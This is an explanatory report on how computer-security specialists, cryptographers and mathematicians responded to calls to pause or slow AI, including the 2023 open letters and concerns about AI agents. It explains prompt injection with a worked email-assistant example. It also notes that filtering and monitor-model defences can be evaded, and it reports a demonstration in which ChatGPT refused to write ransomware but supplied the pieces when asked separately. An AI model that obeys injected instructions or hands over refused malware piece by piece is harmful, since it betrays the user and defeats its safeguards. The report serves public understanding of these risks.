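# What technical specialists outside alignment research have said about pausing or slowing AI development

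## What is being asked for, and by whom

Since about 2017, specialists in computer security, cryptography, mathematics and neighbouring fields have argued in public over whether artificial intelligence (AI) development should slow down. None of them works in alignment research, the field that has long supplied arguments for slowing AI. Some signed the March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians from the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, told its president that the pace of AI had become an emergency. In December 2026, US government agencies and a group of large technology companies urged organisations to replace their encryption sooner because AI had become good at the mathematics it relies on. They did not ask anyone to build AI more slowly. Others in the same professions think the alarm is overdone.

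### Alignment research and those outside it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) separates it from control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. Much of the field worries about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as a situation where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

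Misalignment, in which a system pursues aims nobody intended, makes loss of control more likely but is not the same thing. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, and good enough safety measures might keep even an unaligned one under control. People disagree about whether any measures would be good enough for a very capable system. Many outside specialists work on such measures. A security engineer, for example, can try to contain a system without having a theory about its aims.

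Alignment research has no sharp boundary. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers into AI safety, which includes alignment research, and AI ethics, which deals with bias, accountability and present harms. They found that 83% of co-author links were between people in the same group. Yet of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, about half had papers in both. The study covers twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, so most cryptographers and safety engineers would not appear in it.

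Specialists outside alignment research bring different kinds of knowledge. Security researchers study how attackers break into systems. Cryptographers design codes and study how to break them. Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists can test AI on problems they understand better than almost anyone, which is why Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, claims that mathematicians can see the speed of progress "independently, and very clearly". Safety engineers work on machinery whose failure can kill; *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats their perspective as distinct from that of AI safety practitioners. Biologists can judge how far a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen. Machine-learning researchers in other specialities, such as computer vision, build the technology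 but don't work on its alignment.

Specialists' employers, more than their subjects, make it hard to decide who counts as outside alignment research. Steve Weis is a security engineer and Levent Alpöge a mathematician, but both work for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Phillip Isola, a computer-vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who signed the 2023 letter, had earlier spent a year as a visiting scientist at OpenAI. An academic who joins a laboratory's safety team for a year or two and then returns to the university is even harder to classify.

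In such cases, this report classifies people by their current work and the basis of their argument, and states any tie to an AI company. A cryptographer who has returned from a safety team counts as an outsider when arguing about cryptography. If the same person argues that AI systems will acquire dangerous aims, that counts as the alignment argument. Anyone employed by an AI company counts as an insider, whatever their discipline.

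The mathematicians applied a stricter test in their September 2026 *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the Royal Society's president, declaring that none of them had "any significant involvement with AI companies". Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, supported the letter but could not sign because he had collaborated with the industry. The strict test protects signatories from accusations of self-interest but excludes some of the people who know the models best. It also misses other kinds of interest. Chris Peikert, a University of Michigan cryptographer who has called for AI laboratories to share their strongest models with academics, is also chief scientific officer of the Algorand Foundation, a blockchain organisation.

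### The separate requests

A *pause* is a halt in training AI systems above some level of capability, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The standard example is the 2023 letter, whose request covered "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" (quoted in Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). GPT-4 was then OpenAI's leading frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at the time. Such a pause leaves every existing model in use.

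A *slowdown* deliberately reduces the pace of development without halting it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for one in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. A call to slow down without specifics is easier to endorse than a pause and harder to check, since it sets no threshold that a company could visibly cross.

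In a *staged release*, a developer gives a finished model to a few users first and to others later, usually to give defenders a head start. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) recounts that Anthropic did this with Mythos, restricting it to vetted organisations. But a staged release limits only who outside the developer can use a model. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a new theoretical attack on a family of codes. It had found the attack with models it had not released to anyone, so no restriction on release could have prevented the discovery.

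*Limits on what agents may do* concern how AI is used. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Casper and colleagues list ten principles for managing agents, including interruptibility, human oversight and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Security engineers applied least privilege to ordinary software for decades before anyone built an AI agent. A company could follow all ten principles and keep training larger models at full speed.

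Someone may also ask for *a halt to one line of research*. The usual precedent is the voluntary moratorium that biologists agreed to in 1974 on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They lifted it soon afterwards. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which over 150 mathematicians signed, makes a weaker request that leaves the decision to each researcher's conscience. It urged colleagues to weigh the consequences of their research and "if necessary withdraw from harmful work", according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*.

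The last request is for *faster defence with no slowdown*. On 2 December 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed US government advice to move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption and signature methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. They wanted organisations to "accelerate the migration as soon as possible", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*. The companies whose models had caused the concern were therefore asking everyone who uses encryption to do the work.

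A person can hold several of these six positions at once, such as supporting both a pause and better defences. Some public warnings contain none of the six. The mathematicians who wrote to Nurse called on the Royal Society to tell government and the media that the situation was an emergency. A fellow of the Society could agree with that and still oppose a pause.

### Terms from security and cryptography

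Security specialists begin with a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what the defender must protect. A bank needs different measures against a lone thief with a stolen password than against a foreign intelligence service. In AI, someone worried about a criminal renting a public model has reason to ask for a staged release. Holding back a public release does much less against a state that can steal the model or train its own.

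A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. *Coordinated disclosure* means telling those who can fix a vulnerability before telling the public, so that they have time to issue a patch, a small update that removes the flaw. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that in October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network. Bitcoin Core's developers confirmed the bug and issued patches before anyone published it.

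Codes can fail in a way that no patch repairs. The security of a public-key code, the kind that lets strangers communicate privately over the internet, rests on a *hardness assumption*: the unproved belief that a certain mathematical problem takes too long to solve. For RSA, a widely used older code, the problem is finding the prime factors of a very large number. Many of the newer codes use lattices, which Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, describes as combinations of vectors in a space of many dimensions. Given vectors b₁, …, bₙ, the lattice consists of every sum

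a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

in which the a's are whole numbers. One basic problem is to find the shortest vector in the lattice other than zero. In two dimensions a person can do it on squared paper. In many hundreds of dimensions, with a badly chosen set of starting vectors, nobody knows a practical method, and cryptographers have no proof that none exists.

Knodel (2026) stresses in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that an assumption can weaken without any working code breaking. The attack that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is an example. It solves certain lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. Anthropic said that the attack is much slower than existing methods at real key sizes (quoted in The Block, *A complete nothingburger*, 2026). The company nonetheless lowered its long-term confidence in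 the family of lattices involved.

Coordinated disclosure works less well for this kind of finding. Anthropic shared its drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government in advance. But if a hardness assumption fails outright, the code in every system that relies on it has to be replaced, which takes years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has set January 2031 as the target for just the highest-priority steps of the move to post-quantum cryptography. A researcher who kept a mathematical result private for that long could not be confident that nobody else would find it.

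### When a profession holds a position

A profession can hold a position only if it has a body with a defined membership, a procedure by which that body decides, and a text that the body adopts. Otherwise, only individual members hold views, and readers need to know how many and which ones.

The strongest evidence is a vote or formal statement by a professional body. Cryptographers provide a clear case, though it concerned surveillance, not AI. At a members' meeting of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) in May 2014, Phillip Rogaway argued from the floor that the association's charter obliged it to serve the public welfare and that the community had failed to condemn mass surveillance. He proposed a statement, according to the minutes (IACR, 2014). The members adopted it unanimously, and the published text opens by repudiating mass surveillance in their name (IACR,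 2014).

The unanimous vote may have come from a small group, since a straw poll on another matter at the same meeting drew only 41 votes. When a member proposed in 2015 that the association thank Edward Snowden, who had leaked the surveillance documents, another replied that this would need a formal vote, according to the minutes of the IACR (2015). Given such caution, we can infer little about what members think of AI from a professional body's silence on it.

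A survey can estimate how opinion in a profession divides, including among people who would never sign a letter, but it cannot commit the profession to anything. Its value depends on whom the researchers asked, how many answered and how the questions were worded.

An open letter shows who was willing to sign it, but not how many people saw it and declined. *Academics petition for end to 'blanket surveillance'* (2014) reports that more than 250 academics signed a petition in January 2014 against the same surveillance that the cryptographers later condemned. The petition had more signatures than the 41 votes in that straw poll, but it still bound no institution. A signature also doesn't prove that the signer agrees with the request. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the 2023 letter and received 37 contributions. Almost none of those who replied had much hope of a six-month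 pause when they signed, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi told them he "disagreed with almost every line".

Letters from the same profession can also send different messages. The Leiden Declaration told governments not to "believe the hype" about AI's mathematical ability. Three and a half months later, mathematicians wrote in a letter to Nurse that the models' progress in mathematics had persuaded them not to dismiss warnings about AI as hype. The models had improved in between, and the two groups were not answering quite the same question, so both may have been right. Anyone who cites one letter as the view of mathematicians has to account for the other.

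A letter has more standing if an institution has actually endorsed it. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes the Leiden Declaration as endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, whereas The Straits Times quotes an endorsement by the union's vice-president, Ulrike Tillmann. Support from an officer is weaker evidence of institutional backing than a decision by the union. The letter to Nurse came from fellows of the Royal Society and was sent to the Society, so it is not the Society's own statement.

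Small expert groups need separate treatment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 researchers who assessed Anthropic's lattice attack, advised organisations to continue the post-quantum transition. Because the group examined the work, its judgement on whether the attack threatens real systems carries more weight than a thousand signatures. However, its members take part as individuals, and a technical finding about one attack doesn't show what cryptographers in general think about the pace of AI.

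A remark by a single specialist, on a panel or in an interview, ranks lowest. It can introduce an argument worth taking seriously, but it isn't a collective view, even if the specialist is famous. Michael Harris, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration, complained that people keep turning to Tao as if he were "the voice through which mathematics speaks". A show of hands is only slightly better. At an industry event on post-quantum cryptography in Amsterdam on 3 December 2026, a speaker asked whose organisation had an emergency plan in case AI broke RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used method. No hands went up, according to The Straits Times' *Don't panic*. That is striking because the audience had come to discuss replacing those methods, though some people may not have wanted to raise a hand in front of their competitors.

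## 2017 to 2023: from doubt about AI to the first open letters

### The cryptographers' panels

At the 2017 RSA Conference, a large trade gathering for the computer security industry, the annual panel of famous cryptographers was unimpressed by AI. Ron Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA code, was "skeptical there will be much of an impact", according to Threatpost's *Cryptographers Dismiss AI, Quantum Computing Threats*. Susan Landau, who works on cybersecurity policy, granted that AI could process a lot of data but doubted that it would pick out serious attacks. Adi Shamir of Israel's Weizmann Institute, another co-inventor of RSA, was more hopeful about defence, because machines are well suited to spotting departures from normal behaviour. But he did not expect AI to find new zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, because he thought that took ingenuity and originality.

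Pindrop, a voice-security company that covered the same panel, reported that Shamir also thought ordinary mathematics was more likely than a quantum computer to break RSA. He saw no guarantee that this wouldn't happen in the next 20 or 30 years. Nine years later, US agencies gave AI's skill at mathematics as their reason for replacing encryption sooner.

By 2021 specialists were complaining that AI was too unreliable to use, whereas earlier they had complained that it was too weak to matter. Summarising a discussion in *Best 11 Quotes From Cryptographers' Panel*, Peters (2021) wrote that machine learning caused "pressing practical issues", while quantum attacks worried the panellists little. Shamir called machine-learning systems "totally untrustworthy", referring to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a system misreads them. Until researchers solved that problem,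 he said, he would worry about deploying any big system that no one understood. Carmela Troncoso, a privacy researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, thought people should ask instead whether they trusted the organisations using the technology.

On the 2022 panel, Shamir described a cat picture that a neural network classifies as guacamole after a small change to the image (Infosecurity Magazine, 2022). He also mentioned ten ordinary-looking "master faces" that leading face-recognition programs would wrongly match to 40% of the people on earth, according to McLellan's near-transcript, *RSAC 2022* (2022). Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, said that thousands of papers in four years had brought little progress against such attacks, and that she expected the field to still be fighting them in 20 years. None of this was a call for slower development. Shamir's 2021 remark came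 closest, but it was about putting systems into use.

In April 2023, Shamir told the panel that until the previous year he had expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. "I've completely changed my mind as a result of last year's developments," he said, as quoted by Schwartz (2023), in *RSA Cryptographers' Panel Talks Quantum Computing and AI*. He said ChatGPT wrote perfect English and could hold a conversation, so he expected people to misuse it "on a massive scale" for social engineering, which means tricking people instead of breaking into machines. Whitfield Diffie, who pioneered public-key cryptography with Martin Hellman, also thought chatbots seemed good at what he called human engineering.

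Shamir's view changed a little less than Cisco Talos' *Threat Source newsletter* (2023) suggested. It described a 180-degree turn from the year before, when he had supposedly not been very concerned. In McLellan's account of the 2022 panel, he was already complaining that neural networks failed the people who relied on them. In 2023 he added that they might work very well for criminals. He did not base his explanation on zero-days, which in 2017 he had thought were beyond AI.

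Others at the same conference wanted defenders to adopt AI faster. SiliconANGLE's *Ocean's roar of generative AI and expanding dark web* (2023) quotes Rohit Ghai, the chief executive of RSA Security, as saying, "Without good AI, bad AI will take us for a ride." Ghai's company sells security products, so he had an interest in that conclusion, but a demonstration at the conference gave it some support. Stephen Sims of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, showed that ChatGPT refused to write ransomware when asked outright but produced the pieces when asked for them one at a time. Criminals already had access to that model, and a halt in training larger ones would not have changed that.

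### The March 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Fortune (2023) and others shortened the request to a six-month moratorium, which is how most people remember it.

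Under the letter's proposal, the pause would be "public and verifiable" and include all the key developers. If they did not agree quickly, governments would impose one. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit, so that any system that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Most AI research would continue during the pause.

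The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" did not specify how to measure power. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation went into GPT-4. The pause was also meant to be verifiable. Checking that nobody was training a larger model would have required tracking large pools of computing power, and the institute listed such tracking among the things that developers and policymakers still had to build. For at least the first six months, verification would therefore have depended largely on companies' assurances.

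The institute put its reasons mostly as questions. It asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation. The first two concern what people and companies do with AI, and the last two belong to the alignment argument. The complaint behind all four was that laboratories were racing to build systems that no one, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. Shamir had said something similar in 2021, but he concluded that people should be wary of deploying such systems, whereas the institute wanted nobody to train the next ones.

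The institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and from the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else first saw it when they were asked to sign. Specialists from other fields had no part in drafting the argument they endorsed, which helps explain why so many later qualified their support.

Few well-known security specialists signed. The Future of Life Institute printed a sample of just over a hundred prominent names with a copy of the letter dated 5 May, when it had 27,565 signatures. The closest to a cryptographer in the sample is Adam Smith of Boston University, who shared the Gödel Prize for work on privacy in data analysis. Other technical signers from outside alignment research include Moshe Vardi, who works on logic and the verification of computer systems, the software engineer Grady Booch, and Kang Shin,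 who works on computer systems and networks. Rivest, Shamir, Diffie, Hellman, Landau and the security writer Bruce Schneier are all missing from the sample, though any of them would have been prominent enough to include. The sample can't show how many less famous security engineers were among the other 27,000 signers.

The total is less trustworthy than the sample because people were listed who had not signed. Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of an early version, though neither had signed. The institute told Pirate Wires (*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*) that it had removed both names and tightened its checks, but Altman's name then reappeared and the rapper Ja Rule's was added. Readers on the forum LessWrong (*FLI open letter*) also found the names of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he did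 not support the letter. The institute said the letter had leaked onto social media before it was ready and that people had maliciously added names. By 31 March it was vouching for the names at the top of the list.

Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 signatures in under two months, nearly twice the institute's own count for early May. They don't explain the difference, but they may have included names not yet verified.

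### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, did their study for a data science course. They wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Of the 37 people who contributed, 21 gave interviews and most of the rest filled in a form. The sample is small, leans towards MIT and, as they acknowledge, leaves out everyone who declined to sign. The paper has not been peer reviewed, although the interviewees approved how it represents them. It is good evidence of the range of motives among early signatories, but not of how common each motive was.

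The students' form asked people why they had signed and what they hoped would follow. It also asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, statements such as "I believe that an AI Moratorium is necessary" and a separate statement that one would happen. Another statement compared unintentionally misaligned AI with maliciously applied AI as a concern, a distinction close to the one between the alignment and security arguments. The students charted the ratings in an appendix and based their findings on the interviews and written answers.

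The signers of the open letter who gave their views all thought AI development was moving too fast, but they wanted to reach different audiences. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious while their competitors rushed. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act, because a thousand signatures would make no difference on their own. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, would be satisfied if the public paid attention, even if no moratorium followed.

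Most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. James Koppel, a programming-languages specialist, was an exception. He thought even a 1% chance that powerful AI would wipe out humanity was reason enough not to build it. Vardi focused on what he called the "clear and present danger" rather than the far future. He told the students that he expected phishing emails to become better and more numerous. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, feared fake kidnapping calls made with cloned voices.

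Several signers based their argument on engineering practice, not on a theory of AI systems' goals. Winfield called the industry's habits "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway company that moved fast and broke things. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, said that a civil engineer doesn't build a new kind of bridge and then let the public try it.

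These people often preferred remedies that had little to do with pausing training. Rosman wanted to restrict public access to the largest models, although he also suggested capping the size of models trained in certain domains. Phillip Isola, the computer-vision researcher, would have been more comfortable if AI development happened only in research, and Barto wanted strong rules for industry that did not apply to research. Vardi and Isola, with differing degrees of certainty, raised the idea of regulating advanced systems as tightly as nuclear or biological weapons.

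### Aaronson's refusal

Within days of the letter's release, Scott Aaronson published a blog post, *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), explaining why he had not signed it. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist best known for work on quantum computing, was spending a year at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself and that some of his colleagues there had argued forcefully for slowing down.

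He conceded a good deal at the start. GPT-4's abilities made extreme caution seem to him "far from absurd", and he could imagine AI one day needing the safeguards that surround nuclear weapons. A single major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to win him over to a pause. But first he had four questions for the signers:

1. Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet, whose effects nobody could foresee either?
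2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anyone know when it was safe to resume?
4. Had the signers been calling GPT unimpressive until a week earlier, and if so, how could it now be an existential danger?

Aaronson thought one group, those who agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, could answer all four questions. Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, had just argued in *TIME* that the letter did not go nearly far enough. He wanted a complete shutdown until someone solved alignment, enforced by military strikes on computing centres if necessary. People who share his view could reply that AI differs from every earlier technology because it could be to us what we are to orangutans. They could say that six months is far too short but better than nothing, and that training can resume once we understand the systems well enough to explain mathematically why they won't do harm.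 They would add that GPT-4 is frightening because it is impressive.

Aaronson found this consistent but didn't accept its premise. He thought the story that runs from training GPT-5 to everyone's death had too many gaps, and he could as easily tell one in which GPT-5 helped to save the world. He thought signers who also rejected the first story needed some other reason to treat AI differently from the printing press, and he had not heard one.

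His first question allows for too few kinds of technology. The institute had cited human cloning, inherited changes to human genes, and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous as cases where society had already called a halt, and cloning was halted without proof that it would kill everyone. The comparison is limited because these were narrow lines of research, while GPT-4 was already a commercial product. Winfield's answer is better. The demand for caution would indeed have applied to aeroplanes, and Winfield told Struckman and Kupiec that regulation had made aviation both safe and innovative. But aviation rules require tests before passengers board, so by analogy a company should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, but could keep training in the meantime.

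Aaronson had found a real weakness in the proposed length of the pause. The institute gave no reason for choosing six months and admitted in its FAQ that the measures it wanted would take longer, but it defended the pause as a way to build political will. Aaronson reported one explanation from a colleague who had signed despite his doubts about AI doom. The colleague said that researchers had begun writing papers on ChatGPT's safety problems, and that the release of GPT-4 a few months later made the work obsolete. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into conferences. But the colleague's point was serious, because outside testers can't warn anyone about a model if its successor arrives before they finish.

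The letter was weakest on the question of when to resume. It said people should first be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, but not how to test this or who would decide. Alexis Hunt, one of Aaronson's readers, offered a better answer that didn't depend on any belief in doom. Hunt proposed a pause of about 18 months, long enough for governments to write rules for the problems they could already foresee and short enough to make them do it. Hunt doubted, though, that the US government could write such rules.

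Aaronson's fourth question applies to some signers but doesn't address the security argument. He suggested that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was stupid, GPT-5 ought to be smarter and therefore safer. Shamir called machine learning untrustworthy in 2021 and dangerously fluent in 2023. These claims are compatible, because a system can make absurd mistakes when a bank relies on it and still write excellent phishing emails. A more capable successor might write better ones without being any harder to fool.

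Waiting for a tragedy before regulating AI also has drawbacks. Isola told Struckman and Kupiec that many people take the pragmatic view that "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it". This works when the first catastrophe is small enough to learn from. Rosman worried that with AI there might be only one chance to get something right. Hunt objected that AI might cause few tragedies that anyone could properly blame on it and still do a great deal of harm, spread so thinly that it would show up only in statistics.

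### Other critics, and the reply

Other technical critics thought the letter exaggerated what the systems could do. In their reply, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called it misleading and accused it of ignoring real risks in favour of science fiction. Some researchers whose papers the institute had cited as evidence also objected that the letter overstated the danger, according to a Guardian report relayed in Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*.

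Henry Kautz, an AI researcher, posted a political objection under Aaronson's essay. He thought it was wishful thinking to expect a government moratorium to stay limited to six months or to language models. He predicted years of "crushing defunding" of AI research in the United States and Europe while China kept going.

The Future of Life Institute answered most of this in its FAQ. It responded to the charge of exaggeration by saying that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It added that existing systems could already do harm. In 2022, for instance, researchers had shown that a model built to design medicines could design new biochemical weapons. It said that present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers mattered too, and that the two sets of concerns were "not mutually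 exclusive". On China, it said that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up.

That last answer does not address Kautz's point, since he doubted that the pause would end after six months. The reasoning in the reply about present harms is fair, but the letter's text supports the critics. Its list of questions begins with propaganda and jobs, but discrimination appears only in the FAQ.

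Many of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed would have agreed with the critics about which harms came first. Winfield was angry about the pay and treatment of the people who moderate online content for technology companies. Others talked about misinformation and the concentration of power in a few firms. They accepted or put up with the letter's framing for the attention it would bring, though the critics thought that attention would go to the wrong things.

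### The extinction statement

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published its single-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It calls for the world to treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the same level as preventing pandemics and nuclear war, and it avoided the argument over pauses by not asking for one. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it when it came out on 30 May 2023, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023).

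Dropping the request for a pause changed who was willing to sign. Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), but he signed this one, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Aaronson also signed. He could do so consistently, because someone can want governments to take the risk of extinction seriously without knowing how long a pause should last. For the same reason, the signatures are not evidence of support for a pause or a slowdown.

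The statement also had better-known signers from security than the March letter. Martin Hellman, who invented public-key cryptography with Diffie, signed it, as did Dawn Song, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes as the most cited scholar in computer security and privacy. Her 2022 forecast about adversarial attacks had concerned unreliable systems rather than extinction. The centre listed her among AI scientists and put Hellman under "Other Notable Figures". The one-sentence statement doesn't explain how any signer reached its conclusion, so neither signature shows that cryptography or security research led to it.

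Schneier was among the signers Fung named in a report for CNN. Two days after the statement appeared, he qualified his support in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023), writing that he did not believe AI threatened humanity with extinction. He considered it a risk on the level of pandemics and nuclear war, to be taken seriously without panic, and had understood the statement to mean the same. The headlines about extinction surprised him, though they should not have, since the sentence he signed explicitly refers to extinction. He ended by telling himself to "learn not to sign on to group statements".

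He did accept one danger, which is familiar to security engineers. AI and robots act directly on the physical world, he argued, and they are vulnerable to class breaks, attacks that work against every device of a given type once they work against one. A thief who learns to pick a lock still has to visit each house, but someone who finds a way to take over one model of car through its software can attack every car of that model at once. This danger doesn't depend on a machine having aims of its own, and slowing AI training would do little to protect cars already on the road.

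Schneier also repeated a passage from his 2018 book. It borrowed a joke from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected a long series of grumpy and annoying machines before any truly malevolent ones. Schneier concluded that we would see new security risks coming "long before they get here". Shamir's experience is some evidence against that conclusion. He had followed machine learning closely enough to criticise it on stage two years running, but he changed his mind about what it offered attackers only after ChatGPT was in public use.

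## 2024 and 2025: calls to slow the use of AI agents rather than the training of models

After 2023, technology companies began connecting language models, the programs behind chatbots, to people's email, files and web browsers. Security specialists soon identified a flaw that all the resulting agents share. They mostly wanted companies to deploy agents more slowly and give them less access, and said much less about how fast anyone should train new models.

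### Instructions and data in one channel

A language model takes in a sequence of words and generates a continuation. When someone gives an email assistant a task, the surrounding software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the messages into one sequence for the model. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks who wrote each part or whose instructions the model should follow, so the model can treat a sentence in a stranger's email as a command. The programmer Simon Willison described this problem in 2022 and called it prompt injection.

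Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a caterer she doesn't know, includes a line asking for every summary to end with a pancake recipe. A human secretary would see that the request came from the caterer and ignore it. The assistant may well add the recipe. That is harmless, but if Ana has also allowed the assistant to send and delete messages, a similar line in a stranger's email could make it do those things too.

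Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compared this to a flaw in the American telephone network of the 1960s. AT&T sent control signals down the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who played the right tone into a pay phone could call for free. The company sometimes changed the tones or tried to keep them secret, but it solved the problem only by redesigning its switches to carry control signals on a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s.

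Nobody knows how to do the same for a language model, because users want the text it processes to affect what it does. If a colleague emails Ana asking to move a meeting to Thursday, a useful assistant should check her calendar and suggest a time. It has to act on the colleague's request and ignore the caterer's, though both are polite and in ordinary English. The right choice depends on what Ana would want, which isn't in either message.

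Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by filtering out known attacks, training a model to give priority to the user's instructions, or having a second model inspect incoming text. Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) that each defence creates new openings for attack. An attacker can imitate whatever marks an instruction as trusted, and the second model has the same weakness as the one it protects. They wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs" (large language models). They thought a system could be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. This is an engineering judgement, not a proof, and Schneier had written in 2024 that some researcher would someday find a way to separate data from commands.

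A reader of the 2024 essay objected that people can trick human assistants too, and employers trust them anyway. Schneier replied that we have thousands of years of experience with the mistakes human assistants make, while AI assistants are new and still changing. Another reader commented on the 2025 essay that hospitals and shops are fairly dependable even though the people in them are not. This works when people make different mistakes, because one person can usually catch another's. Such checking helps much less when an attacker searches for one sentence that will mislead every copy of the same assistant.

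### What the security specialists asked for

In 2024 Schneier advised thinking carefully before using language models wherever an attacker might supply the text, which includes most of the internet. He also suggested narrower tools, such as a traffic camera program that only reads number plates, because a general-purpose model might follow instructions on a sign held up to the camera.

In August 2025, Schneier (2025) wrote more bluntly in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* that the latest demonstration of the flaw should make everybody "stop and really think before deploying any AI agents". He said that no existing agent was secure against such attacks and that most of the people developing the technology seemed to be pretending the problem wasn't there. Two months later, he and Raghavan called for building integrity into the design of AI systems so that users can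 trust their inputs and outputs.

These essays contain no call for a pause in training, and their reasoning gives some grounds for opposing one. If the weakness comes from the design of today's models, fixing it will probably mean designing and training different ones. Schneier did include training in his threat model, because an attacker could plant misleading text in the training data. But that risk is a reason to check the data, and it applies to small models as well as large ones.

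Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, based her argument on the access that agents need. Signal encrypts a message on the sender's device and decrypts it on the recipient's, so nobody in between can read it. An agent built into the operating system can read it on either device. TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says* quotes her as saying that an agent would need "something that looks like root permission", which means control over the whole device. She expected the agent to send much of what it found to a company's servers for processing.

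In November 2025 Whittaker told a technology conference in Helsinki that companies were building agents into operating systems in "very reckless" ways, according to Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025). A month later she and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice president for strategy, made the argument at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, they used Microsoft's Recall as their main example. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and turns the text into a searchable record, which can include decrypted Signal messages.

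Security specialists did slow the release of Recall. Microsoft announced it in 2024, postponed it after they objected, and released it in 2025 as an opt-in feature. Tiwari and Whittaker credited this to "technically-grounded collective outrage", but still thought the changes inadequate. Signal had to shield its chats from Recall with a feature that film services use to prevent recording. That feature interferes with the screen readers that some disabled people rely on.

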